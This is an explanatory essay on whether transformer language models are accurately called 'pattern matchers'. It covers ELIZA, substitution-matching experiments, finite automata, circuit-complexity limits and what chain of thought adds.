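# Is "pattern matching" an accurate description of transformer language models?

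## The claim, and what a transformer language model is

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and nearly all large ones use a design called the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. People often call these models pattern matchers, often adding "just" or "merely". Linguists, computer scientists and journalists disagree about whether the description is accurate.

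In June 2025 Tyler Austin Harper wrote in The Atlantic that language models "produce writing not by thinking but by making statistically informed guesses" about the next word. The journalist Kelsey Piper quotes the passage in her reply to him, *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), in The Argument. In August 2025 Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues at Arizona State University concluded that models that write out their reasoning are doing "a sophisticated form of structured pattern matching", as Slashdot reported. In Pomona College's *What Exactly Is AI?* (2026), an interview from November, the computer scientist Joseph Osborn describes language models as mathematical models that predict the most likely next word, using parameters learned from human writing.

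People draw different conclusions from such descriptions. Osborn argues that although humans make language because they are intelligent, it doesn't follow that anything that makes language is intelligent. According to Piper, Harper offers his article as a rebuttal to forecasts that AI will soon transform employment. In IBM's *How smart is machine intelligence?*, the company's Smolinski holds that language models can only match patterns, and he takes this as a reason to think that AI with human-level ability across the board is far off. The abstract of a February 2026 paper on whether language models can draft contracts goes further, stating that they "have no sense of context and cannot reason" (quoted in The AI Report's *Studies Reveal Limitations of Large Language Models in Math and Contract Generation*).

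### Three claims in one phrase

Statements like these run together three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

One claim is about what the model computes. Under this claim, the model answers a prompt by comparing it with patterns learned from its training text, rather than by working out the answer with a more general procedure. Researchers can test this by examining the inside of a trained model, or by finding inputs for which the two methods would give different answers.

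Another is about how the model learned. Its developers trained it to predict text by adjusting its internal numbers to fit examples, so, the argument goes, it can have acquired only statistical regularities of text. Assessing this argument means examining the training procedure and what sorts of program it can and cannot produce.

The last is that the model can never understand, reason, or discover anything new. A list of present failures does not establish this, because the claim is meant to hold for later models too.

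In conversation, people often chain the three claims together, arguing that the model learned by predicting words, so it only matches patterns, so it will never reason. Each "so" is a separate inference, and a person can accept the claim about learning while rejecting the other two.

### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, including whole common words, pieces of rarer words and punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens x₁, …, xₜ, the model returns the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. These probabilities are called the next-token distribution, written P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ).

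Take the prompt "She poured the tea into the". A model might return something like this (the figures are invented for illustration):

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| cup | 0.58 |
| mug | 0.14 |
| pot | 0.07 |
| sink | 0.03 |
| all other tokens together | 0.18 |

If the prompt were "The tea was cold and bitter, so she poured it into the", a good model would give "sink" a much higher probability.

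The model turns the prompt into these probabilities through a long series of multiplications, additions and other simple operations on numbers. Some of the numbers come from the prompt. The rest are the model's parameters, which are set during training and stay fixed while people use the model. The smallest version of GPT-2 has about 124 million parameters, and GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion.

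The model first replaces each token with a list of numbers (768 in the smallest GPT-2), then passes these lists through a stack of layers (12 in that model). Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, brings information to each position from earlier positions, using weights computed from the input itself. The second, a small neural network, transforms the list at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a score zᵢ for every token i in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The model's parameters determine what the layers compute, so two models with the same design can compute very different things.

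A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at a time. GPT-2's is 1,024 tokens. Many current models accept hundreds of thousands, enough for several books.

To write more than one token, the surrounding program picks a token from the distribution, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The program can pick the most probable token every time, or it can draw one at random according to the probabilities, in which case "mug" would come up about 14 times in 100 in the example. Chat products generally allow some randomness. Miller (2026) points out in *Humanity's Best Invention* that the newest models still generate text this way, as the first GPT did eight years earlier.

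### Pretraining, post-training and chain of thought

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of a large body of text, much of it from the internet. For each position in the text, the training program takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of these values. If the text in the example above continued with "cup", that position would contribute −ln 0.58, or about 0.54, whereas "sink" would contribute −ln 0.03, or about 3.5. Gradient descent then changes each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the program repeats this process many times.

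Pretraining produces a base model, which behaves differently from a chatbot. Piper ran the base version of GPT-2 on her laptop and typed "who was the president in 1880". The model continued the sentence with "and the first president ever to resign under fire". When she added an instruction to answer in iambic pentameter, it produced prose about a Mrs. Taylor and some old letters. GPT-2 is weak by current standards, as Piper says, but the example shows that pretraining rewards likely continuations of text, and in ordinary text a question is often followed by something other than its answer.

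Post-training is the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Developers train the model on chosen examples, such as instructions paired with good responses, and on human judgements of which of two answers is better. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training strengthens whatever led to the rewarded ones, such as code that passed its tests. Given the same request for iambic pentameter, Claude wrote Piper a poem about Rutherford B. Hayes, who was president in 1880. Post-training changes the model's parameters, but the model still outputs one next-token distribution after another.

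Many recent models also write at length before they answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, describe chain of thought as a technique that lets a model put a multi-step rationale into words before its final answer. Asked for 17 × 24, a model may first write that 17 × 20 is 340 and that 17 × 4 is 68. Those tokens are then in its context window, so it can use them to arrive at 408. Models post-trained to write this way are called reasoning models. Barez and colleagues argue that the written steps can give a misleading account of how a model reached its answer.

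### Where the language comes from, and who uses it now

Much of the vocabulary of this dispute comes from two papers that the linguist Emily Bender co-wrote. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only on linguistic form, such as strings of text, cannot learn meaning. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that someone can use e to evoke. Intents concern something outside language, and the text contains only the expressions. They illustrate the argument with an octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable between two islands. The octopus is very good at statistics and learns to imitate one of the islanders in small talk, but it has never seen a rope or a coconut. When the other islander asks for help building a weapon against a bear, it cannot give a useful answer.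 By "language model" Bender and Koller mean any system trained only to predict strings.

The phrase "stochastic parrot", in which "stochastic" means involving chance, comes from the following year. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) is mainly about the costs and social harms of ever larger models. It notes that older n-gram models predict each word from a handful of preceding words, while transformers take in far longer stretches and produce text that seems coherent over paragraphs. Bender and her colleagues argue that the reader supplies this coherence. They describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities about how the forms combine, "without any reference to meaning".

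Bender still holds to the description. In *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions* (May 2026), she addresses the charge that she calls models "just" stochastic parrots, and notes that "just" evokes a scale or ranking. Benjamin Riley argues for the metaphor in *In defense of stochastic parrots*. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of neural networks, describes reasoning models as an attempt to rescue language models from inherent limitations in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM. He credits the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati with showing that these models' written reasoning amounts to less than its admirers think.

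Among the critics, Piper objects that the phrase "next-token predictor" leaves out post-training. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that the phrase confuses levels of description. Gyges, in *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, holds that Bender and Koller's argument, even if sound, covers only models trained on text prediction alone, whereas developers now also train leading models on images and on the results of running code. Newsroom America's *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* (2026) describes recent work by the Yale linguist Tom McCoy, who says that advanced models grasp symbolic structure. McCoy has also reported weaknesses in transformers, and Bender and Koller cite a 2019 study of his which found that BERT, an early transformer, passed a test of logical inference by relying on crude cues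 such as overlapping words.

Other researchers fit neither camp. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, accept the phrase but reject its use as a put-down. They gave models sentences with most or all of the content words replaced by nonsense, and the models recovered much of the meaning, turning "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" into "He dragged a spare chair". Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute calls AI an "alien intelligence" in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) and says that science lacks adequate methods for measuring it.

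The dispute has continued even though the models can now do much more. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), John Pavlus recalls that a team at Apple credibly described the reasoning of such models as an illusion, and that the models then won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In May 2026 a general-purpose model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one attempt. Pavlus still considers the scientific interpretation unsettled.

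### Four labels that differ

"Look-up table", "next-token predictor", "stochastic parrot" and "pattern matcher" mean different things, though people tend to use them interchangeably. A small sum, "17 + 25 =", is enough to show the differences.

A look-up table stores inputs with their outputs. It can return 42 for "17 + 25 =" only if it has an entry for that input. Calling a model a look-up table therefore means saying that it memorised its answers word for word.

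"Next-token predictor" describes a model's task and the form of its output. A model that gives "42" a high probability as the answer to an addition problem is a next-token predictor whether it memorised the answer, guessed from similar problems or carried out the addition.

"Stochastic parrot" is mainly a claim about meaning. On Bender and Koller's definition, a right answer would not show that the model connects "42" with anything outside the text. Randomness matters less than the name suggests, because the same objection would apply to a program that always chose the most probable token, which involves no randomness. The essay *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* distinguishes at least seven claims made under the label, including that language models are Markov chains over tokens and that their competence is brittle pattern-matching.

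Unlike a look-up table, a pattern matcher can answer a sum it has never encountered, provided the sum fits a pattern it has. Calling a model a pattern matcher is therefore a claim about its method, but a loose one, because "pattern" can mean several things. A pattern could be the string "17 + 25", a resemblance to sums with similar digits, or the rule for carrying a ten. A model that had learned the carrying rule would be doing arithmetic. *Against LLM Reductionism*, another essay on these labels, attributes much of the disagreement to people meaning different things when they say that a system is "just" pattern matching.

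## Four meanings of "pattern matching"

People use "pattern matching" in at least four ways. Exact matching tests whether an input contains a predefined string or form. Similarity matching bases its answer on how closely an input resembles stored templates or examples. Substitution matching handles a new input by replacing parts of it with others that behaved similarly in training. In the broad sense, pattern matching is any response cued by regularities, however abstract.

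These meanings imply very different limits on what a model can do. Exact, similarity and substitution matching each predict failure on particular inputs, while the wide sense predicts almost no failures.

### Exact matching and ELIZA

In computer science, pattern matching usually means exact matching. A search for "cat" in a text editor finds those three letters in "concatenate" but not in "kitten". Programmers write looser patterns as regular expressions, but an input still either fits the pattern or does not. For example, "c.t" matches a "c", any one character and a "t". Search programs often run these expressions on finite automata, simple machines that read one symbol at a time.

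A program can hold a conversation this way. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, described a chatbot that he had written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and whose most famous set of rules imitates a psychotherapist. Each rule pairs a template with a recipe for the reply. One of his examples has the template (0 YOU 0 ME) and the recipe (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU). The 0 stands for any number of words, and the 3 stands for the third part of the user's sentence. If the user types "It seems that you hate me", the program does the following:

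1. It scans the sentence for keywords, finds "you" and looks up the templates listed under that word.
2. It fits the template to the sentence, which splits it into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me".
3. It puts the third part into the recipe and prints "WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I HATE YOU".

If the user types "It seems that you hate", this template doesn't match because the sentence has no "me". The program then tries others, ending with (0 YOU 0), which matches any sentence containing "you". When it finds no keyword, it prints a stock remark or a reply based on something the user said earlier. In Weizenbaum's published conversation, the user types "Bullies." and ELIZA prints a question about whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come here, which she had mentioned near the start.

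The rules apply regardless of what the words mean. Weizenbaum describes a template that turns "I am very unhappy these days" into "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" The same template would turn "I am Tuesday" into "How long have you been Tuesday?"

*ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) describes how researchers got the original ELIZA code running again. Using the rules Weizenbaum printed in 1966, the restored program reproduced his published conversation except in two places. In *Inventing ELIZA* (2026), Berry, Ciston and colleagues argue that ELIZA was always more than the simple pattern-matching therapist people remember, because Weizenbaum designed it as a general platform that could run many sets of rules.

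A language model that only did exact matching would be confined to forms already on its list. It could do nothing with the nonsense words that Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas gave to their models, because those words appear in no training text. But a program that can repeatedly match and rewrite its input has no such general limit. Friedman, Panigrahi and Chen (2024) point out in *Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers* that the ELIZA framework is Turing complete, so with suitable rules and enough time and memory, it could carry out any computation that any computer can. The proof, by Hay and Millican, uses a type of rule, absent from the recovered code, that rewrites the input and sends it back for matching as many times as necessary.

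Friedman and colleagues also trained transformers from scratch on artificial ELIZA conversations. The transformers soon learned to pick the right rule, but had more trouble copying the user's words into the reply. They tended to copy by finding an earlier occurrence of the same few tokens and repeating whatever came next. This goes wrong when a passage contains the same sequence twice, a mistake ELIZA never makes. So even when the task consisted of exact matching, the transformers learned only to approximate it.

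### Similarity matching

Similarity is a matter of degree. A simple program for reading handwritten digits can store one typical image of each digit, compare a new image with all ten and return the digit whose image is closest. A nearest-neighbour program instead stores every training example, finds the one closest to a new input and returns that example's answer.

Suppose such a program has to classify the sum 17 + 25 as odd or even, and it measures distance by how much the two numbers differ from those in a stored sum. The closest sums it could have stored, apart from 17 + 25 itself, are 16 + 25, 18 + 25, 17 + 24 and 17 + 26. All four are odd, and 17 + 25 is even, so the program gets it wrong whichever of them it uses. A program that matches by similarity should therefore answer well close to its training examples and badly wherever a small change in the input reverses the answer.

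That prediction depends on how distance is measured. If the program compared only the last digits of the numbers, 17 + 25 would be next to 37 + 45, and the problem would become easy. If "similar" meant "having the same answer", similarity matching could never fail. A claim of this kind can be tested only after someone specifies which inputs count as similar.

It is difficult to tell which inputs a language model treats as similar, because training shapes the measure of similarity. A transformer represents text as lists of numbers, and we can think of these lists as positions in a space. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that in such spaces, what a network learns about one region carries over to nearby regions. But each layer moves the positions, and two inputs that look different as text can end up close together. Researchers have to examine the trained model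 to find out which ones do.

### The wide sense, and the word "just"

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, use Howard Margolis's description of cognition as "built out of sequences of patterned responses to cues". The patterns can be knowledge at any level of abstraction. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas likewise count as patterns everything from fixed idioms such as "kick the bucket" to the order of subject, verb and objects.

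By this standard, the rule for carrying a ten is a pattern. The cue is a column of digits that adds up to more than nine, and the response is to write the last digit of the sum and carry one. Every step of every computer program would also qualify. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, only follows the rows of a table. Each row gives a state of the machine and a symbol on its tape, then lists what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. Each row is therefore a patterned response to a cue, yet with the right table the machine can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can.

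So in the wide sense of "pattern matching", saying that a model "just" matches patterns suggests a limit but doesn't rule out any task a computer could perform. In *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, Aaronson coined "Justaism" for arguments that go from "it's just a next-token predictor" or "it's just a stochastic parrot" to the conclusion that AI overtaking people is a fantasy. He points out that whether AI will surpass human performance is a separate question from whether it will ever truly think.

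*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* calls it the "Redescription Fallacy" to argue that a system cannot have some ability because its operations can also be described in less impressive terms. By the same reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers that strike strings. The argument needs evidence that a system fitting the less impressive description cannot do the task. *Against LLM Reductionism* can therefore grant that language models are "in a sense, pattern matching" without weakening its case.

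Critics who say "just pattern matching" after a model fails a reworded problem often mean something narrower. In Studdiford and Lupyan's version, a pattern matcher responds to the whole content of a problem, including details that don't affect the right answer. In their example, a person called Ali is south of Chicago and turns around. Chicago is still north of Ali, and it would still be north of a painting that was turned around. A system that applied the abstract rule would do equally well on both questions. A pattern matcher might do worse on the painting, because a painting suggests an indoor scene, where people seldom think in compass directions. This definition excludes reasoning that ignores content, such as a calculator's addition.

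### Substitution matching, and a worked example

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, define pattern matching precisely enough to predict which inputs a learner can answer. They propose that a learner can treat two input fragments as interchangeable if they gave the same result whenever they appeared in the same surroundings.

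Suppose that each input has three tokens, naming a person, a relation and a question. The data here are invented:

| Input | Answer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, mother, birthplace | Lisbon | in training |
| Ben, boss, birthplace | Lisbon | in training |
| Ana, mother, job | surgeon | in training |
| Dev, teacher, language | Dutch | in training |
| Ben, boss, job | ? | unseen, inside coverage |
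| Dev, teacher, job | ? | unseen, outside coverage |

"Ana, mother" and "Ben, boss" had the same answer when the question was "birthplace". The learner can therefore change "Ben, boss, job" to "Ana, mother, job" and answer "surgeon". This is correct if Ana's mother and Ben's boss are the same person, say Clara, whose name never appears in the data.

Swapping fragments doesn't help with "Dev, teacher, job". The learner has seen both "Dev, teacher" and "job", but "Dev, teacher" never shared a question with any other fragment. Dev's teacher might also be Clara, but the training data would not show it.

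One shared answer is thin evidence, of course, since two different people can come from Lisbon. The definition therefore includes a number k for the amount of evidence required. Let f be the function that gives the right answer to each input, D the set of training inputs, and I some but not all of the positions in an input. Two fragments a and a′ are functionally k-equivalent at I if they meet two conditions:

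- D contains at least k different pairs of inputs that have a and a′ respectively at the positions I and are identical everywhere else.
- For every such pair x and x′ in D, f(x) = f(x′).

In the example, I consists of the first two positions, and "Ana, mother" and "Ben, boss" are equivalent for k = 1. If the data also gave both the same age, they would be equivalent for k = 2. If the ages differed, they would not be equivalent at all.

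Chang and colleagues then define a substitution graph, which has a point for every possible input and a line between any two inputs that differ only by a swap of equivalent fragments. An input is in the k-coverage of D if it is a training input or if a path of lines connects it to one. A path can have many steps, so a learner may need a chain of swaps. Substitution matching is generalisation within this coverage. The training data and the choice of k determine which inputs are covered, whatever the design or size of the model.

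### What networks did on random two-hop tasks

To test the idea, Chang and colleagues built tasks of the form f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃). They call these two-hop tasks because the learner has to use the first two tokens to find a hidden middle value, then combine that value with the third token to find the answer. Both f₁ and f₂ were tables filled in at random. With 50 tokens, each table had 2,500 entries, and the training data could draw on 70 percent of them. Their main network used the GPT-2 design with 96 million parameters, and it started from random parameters, with no earlier training on text.

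On inputs that needed a table entry absent from training, accuracy stayed at about 1 in 50, the level of chance, however long training went on. The missing entries were random, so no person or program could have worked them out from the training data. The result confirms that the researchers had left no other way to find the answer, but it does not reveal a weakness peculiar to transformers.

With 5,000 training examples, every test input made from familiar table entries was inside coverage for k = 1, but this did not ensure that the network learned them. With 10,000 examples, it learned inputs with many supporting contexts much sooner than those with few. Chang and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why language models have trouble with rare combinations of familiar things.

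The researchers also found that, at certain layers, the network produced similar lists of numbers for fragments that led to the same middle value. Replacing those numbers with ones from another input pushed the network towards that input's answer. In terms of the example, the network had formed something that stood for Clara, although no training example mentioned her. A system can therefore be a pattern matcher in this sense and still work through an intermediate step.

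### How much data substitution needs

Chang and colleagues proved how the amount of data must grow with the number of tokens, n. A rough version of the argument goes as follows. There are about n³ possible inputs, so with N random training examples, each input is in the training set with probability p ≈ N/n³. About n fragments lead to each middle value, and the learner has to link them all together through shared contexts. Two fragments share np² contexts on average, and when that number is small, the chance that they share at least k is roughly (np²)ᵏ. A random graph of n points becomes connected when the chance of a line between two points is about 1/n, leaving out logarithms. Setting (np²)ᵏ equal to 1/n and solving for N gives

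N ≈ nᶜ, with c = 2.5 − 0.5/k.

The exponent c is 2 for k = 1 and 2.25 for k = 2, and it approaches 2.5 as k grows.

For comparison, the researchers looked for the smallest training set that let a network reach 99 percent accuracy on new combinations soon after it had learned the training examples. They repeated this with vocabularies of 50 to 200 tokens. The measured exponent was 2.26 for the main network, so doubling the number of tokens multiplied the data needed by almost five. The exponent was 2.13 for a network with 68 million parameters and 2.28 for one with 1.5 billion, so making the network about twenty times larger did not lower it. Mamba, a design that carries a running state through the text instead of using attention, also gave an exponent in the predicted range.

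The theory allows any value from 2 to 2.5 depending on k, and the experiment does not fix k separately, so the close match between 2.25 and 2.26 is weaker evidence than it might seem. The lack of improvement with size is stronger evidence that the data determines the requirement on these tasks.

### One token with two effects

Substitution works for fewer fragments when a token affects the answer in two ways. Suppose the question is "greeting", and Ana calls Clara "Mum" while Ben calls her "Dr Reis". The relation now helps to identify the person and also affects the answer directly. "Ana, mother" and "Ben, boss" are no longer interchangeable, even though both identify Clara. Only fragments with the same relation can still replace each other, such as "Ana, mother" and "Carl, mother" if Carl is Ana's brother.

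Chang and colleagues built a random task of this kind, in which x₂ feeds into both f₁ and f₂. The main network failed to generalise fully even when its training set contained nearly all the possible combinations. A 1.5-billion-parameter version did not do significantly better, and Mamba failed in a similar way. The main network reached 96 percent accuracy after 36,000 passes through the data, but it still represented the same middle value differently for different values of x₂.

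Chain of thought helped in part. The researchers trained networks to write out the middle values before the answer, which turns one long problem into a series of short ones. This reduced the exponent on a three-hop task from 2.58 to 1.76 and made it nearly the same for two, three and five hops. On the task where x₂ acts twice, accuracy improved but remained imperfect under training that was enough for the ordinary two-hop task. These chains were a few tokens in a fixed format, so the result may not apply to reasoning models, which can write at length and try several approaches.

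### Other ways to generalise

Chang and colleagues filled their tables at random so that a network would have little to rely on except substitution. Their experiments therefore show what substitution can achieve when it is almost the only method available, not that language models trained on ordinary text have no other method. They write that such models seem to generalise far beyond what pattern matching alone allows, and they treat success outside coverage as a sign that a model is using something else. Finding such successes in a commercial model would be hard, because their procedure for computing coverage applies to inputs of a fixed length and requires the training data.

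Chang and colleagues describe two further mechanisms, in a list they call preliminary. One relies on general properties of a function. Addition gives the same result in either order, so a learner that has learned this can get 25 + 17 from 17 + 25 without having seen the two in any shared context. Another such property is that some part of the input never affects the output. Random tables have no such properties to discover. They also place the "reversal curse", the failure of some models to infer "B is A" after training on "A is B", under this mechanism, because a learner can't make that step by substitution.

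The other mechanism is the reuse of one operation in several places. In the random tasks, f₁ and f₂ were different tables, so learning one didn't help a network with the other. Ordinary problems often use the same operation more than once. Someone who knows how to look up a person's mother can find a grandmother by doing it twice, and someone who can carry a ten in one column can do it in forty. Swapping fragments can't turn two-digit sums into forty-digit ones, because a swap doesn't change the length of the input. Recurrent neural networks have this reuse built in, since they apply the same parameters at every step of a sequence.

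## Finite automata, and how transformers compare with them

A finite automaton is the simplest machine for exact matching. It has a fixed, finite set of states and reads its input one symbol at a time, using a table to find the next state from the current state and the symbol. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard definition, which has five parts: a set of states Q, an alphabet Σ, a transition function δ (the table), a start state q₀ and a set F of accepting states. The automaton accepts a string if it is in an accepting state after the last symbol. In formal language theory, a "language" is any set of strings, and a language is regular if some finite automaton accepts exactly the strings in it.

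Regular expressions are the standard tool for matching text. In their basic form, they combine symbols in sequence, as alternatives (written |), or by repeating them any number of times (written *). For every such expression there is a finite automaton that accepts exactly the strings that fit it, and vice versa. Gwern, in *Regexps Used to Be AI*, traces regular expressions to a 1951 report by the mathematician Stephen Kleene, who was studying what McCulloch–Pitts nets, an early mathematical model of neurons, could respond to.

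### A machine that finds "aba"

Suppose the input contains only the letters a and b, and the task is to spot every "aba". A finite automaton can do this with four states, each recording how much of "aba" the latest letters have completed.

| State | Completed so far | If the next letter is a | If the next letter is b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | go to 1 | stay in 0 |
| 1 | "a" | stay in 1 | go to 2 |
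| 2 | "ab" | go to 3 | go to 0 |
| 3 | "aba" (a match) | go to 1 | go to 2 |

On the input "abaaba", the machine starts in state 0 and passes through 1, 2, 3, 1, 2 and 3. It finds matches after the third and sixth letters. The strings that leave it in state 3 are those that match the expression (a|b)*aba.

This machine does what most people would expect of a pattern matcher. Its output depends only on the last three letters, so a program that stored only the three most recent letters would give the same output.

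### Parity, a pattern with no local sign

Another automaton decides whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s, a task known as parity. It needs two states, "even" and "odd". It starts in "even", switches state whenever it reads a 1, and stays in the same state when it reads a 0. The equivalent regular expression is 0\*1(0\*10\*1)\*0\*.

A program that sees only a window of the string cannot compute parity, because changing any single symbol reverses the answer. If the symbols are random, a program that sees all but one of them can only guess. A nearest-neighbour program fails for the same reason it fails on odd and even sums. Substitution matching, as Chang and colleagues define it, can work for strings of one length, because "11" and "00" are interchangeable everywhere, but it cannot extend to longer strings.

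Parity is nevertheless a regular language, and a search program could test for it. Pattern matching, even in the narrow, exact sense, therefore includes tasks that depend on every symbol of the input. Finite automata are limited because their memory cannot grow with the input.

### How a transformer can skip steps

An automaton takes 100 steps to read 100 symbols, and each step depends on the one before. A recurrent neural network works the same way, updating a list of numbers at each token. A transformer processes all positions at once through a fixed number of layers, so it cannot use one layer for each symbol of a long text.

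Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) showed in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a transformer can reproduce all the states a finite automaton passes through, using a number of layers that grows more slowly than the length of the input. They call such a network a shortcut.

The idea is to treat each letter as a rule that says where every state goes next. Two neighbouring rules combine into one, and this is possible before anyone knows which state the machine is in. Take "abaaba" again, split into "ab", "aa" and "ba":

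- "ab" leaves the machine in state 2, wherever it started.
- "aa" leaves it in state 1, wherever it started.
- "ba" takes states 0 and 2 to state 1, and states 1 and 3 to state 3.

A parallel computer can work out all three rules at once. Combining the first two gives a rule that always ends in state 1, and "ba" then leads from 1 to 3, the correct state. Each round of combining halves the number of rules, so 100 symbols need seven rounds and a million need twenty. Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can do this for any finite automaton, with a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the input length.

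For many automata, the number of layers need not grow with the length of the input. Parity takes a single layer. Attention weights every position equally to compute the share of 1s, which gives their number, and the small neural network in the same layer determines whether that number is odd or even. Liu and colleagues extended this result using the Krohn–Rhodes theorem of 1965, which shows that any automaton can be broken down into simple components. If the only components are memories that can be overwritten and counters that wrap round, like the hours on a clock, a fixed number of layers is enough.

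The exceptions involve more complex shuffling. In one example, a ball is under one of five cups, and each input symbol swaps two of the cups. A five-state automaton can follow the ball, with one state for each cup, but nobody knows a fixed-depth shortcut for it, although there is one for four cups.

Liu and colleagues then trained GPT-2-style transformers, from 1 to 16 layers deep, to output the states of 19 automata on random sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, including the one that tracks the shuffling of five objects, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99 percent accuracy on new sequences. These networks were not look-up tables, because they trained on at most a million sequences, and even two symbols allow about 10³⁰ sequences of that length.

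The transformers did not behave like automata either. Their accuracy on parity fell when Liu and colleagues changed the proportion of 1s, and it fell sharply on strings longer than those in training. The researchers suspected that the network counts the 1s and then recalls whether that number is odd, and they found that it failed on counts that had seldom come up in training. An automaton never counts the 1s, so it cannot fail in this way. On this account, the transformer used general computation to count the 1s and a memorised table to tell whether the count was odd.

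### The limit on one forward pass

A forward pass is one run of the model, from the prompt to the next-token distribution. Theorists study its limits by comparing it with a circuit of threshold gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1, so a single gate can check whether most of the input bits are 1. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. According to *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that one forward pass can solve only problems in TC⁰. The proof assumes that the number of bits in each of the model's values grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length.

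A second class, NC¹, allows the number of layers to grow with the logarithm of the input length but limits each gate to two inputs. All regular languages are in NC¹. The five-cup problem is among the hardest in the class, because if TC⁰ circuits could solve it, they could solve every problem in NC¹. Most theorists expect the two classes to differ. If so, no transformer can follow the ball through sequences of every length in one forward pass.

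Nobody has proved that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026), from June, calls strong lower bounds against TC⁰ a central open problem, and *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy*, from November, still lists TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ as an assumption. Some papers omit this assumption. *M²RNN* (2026) places such tasks "strictly outside" what transformers can express. The question may not stay open for long. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both proved VP ≠ VNP, a famous conjecture about algebraic circuits, though that result does not settle whether TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

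The limit also concerns inputs that grow without end while the model stays the same. Sixteen rounds of combining neighbours in pairs cover 65,536 symbols, so a model with many dozens of layers has enough, in principle, to track five cups through a book-length list of swaps. If it fails after a few thousand swaps, the cause is probably what it learned in training rather than its number of layers.

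Transformers can recognize some languages that finite automata can't. One is Majority, which contains every string with more 1s than 0s. An automaton would have to track how far ahead the 1s are, and that lead can outgrow any finite set of states. A single threshold gate can decide Majority, and so can a layer of attention with equal weights, by checking whether more than half the symbols are 1s. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, the five-cup problem is one that automata can solve and transformers can't, so neither class contains the other.

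That comparison allows the transformer enough precision to count. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* shows how much depends on this. It sorts regular problems into four levels, according to how a program would have to update its variables:

| Level | Kind of update | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R-trivial | set a variable once | let x = 4 |
| Aperiodic | overwrite it with a new value | the "aba" machine |
| Soluble | change it on the basis of its old value | parity |
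| General | swap variables | the five cups |

With logarithmic precision and an idealised form of attention that averages over the best-matching positions, transformers can solve the first three levels. If TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, they can't solve any higher level. With a fixed number of bits and ordinary attention, they can solve only the first level, or part of the second under some ways of rounding. These fixed-precision transformers can do strictly less than finite automata, and that result needs no unproved assumption. Real models use a fixed number of bits but also have a finite context window, so neither idealisation fits them exactly.

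### What chain of thought adds

A model that can write before it answers can easily follow the ball by writing down its position after each swap. Each forward pass then only has to read the last position and the next swap. An automaton works the same way, except that here the text holds the state. When Liu and colleagues trained transformers to write out intermediate states for parity, with attention that favoured recent tokens, the networks stayed perfectly accurate on strings longer than those in training.

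The power this adds depends on how much the model may write. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) credits Merrill and Sabharwal, among others, with showing that chain of thought makes transformers more expressive. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of such results, explains that the model records a machine's state and the contents of its tape in the tokens it writes. One step per symbol is enough to run a finite automaton. If the number of steps can grow as a fixed power of the input length, the model can solve every problem in PTIME, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in that much time. With unlimited steps, it can simulate any Turing machine.

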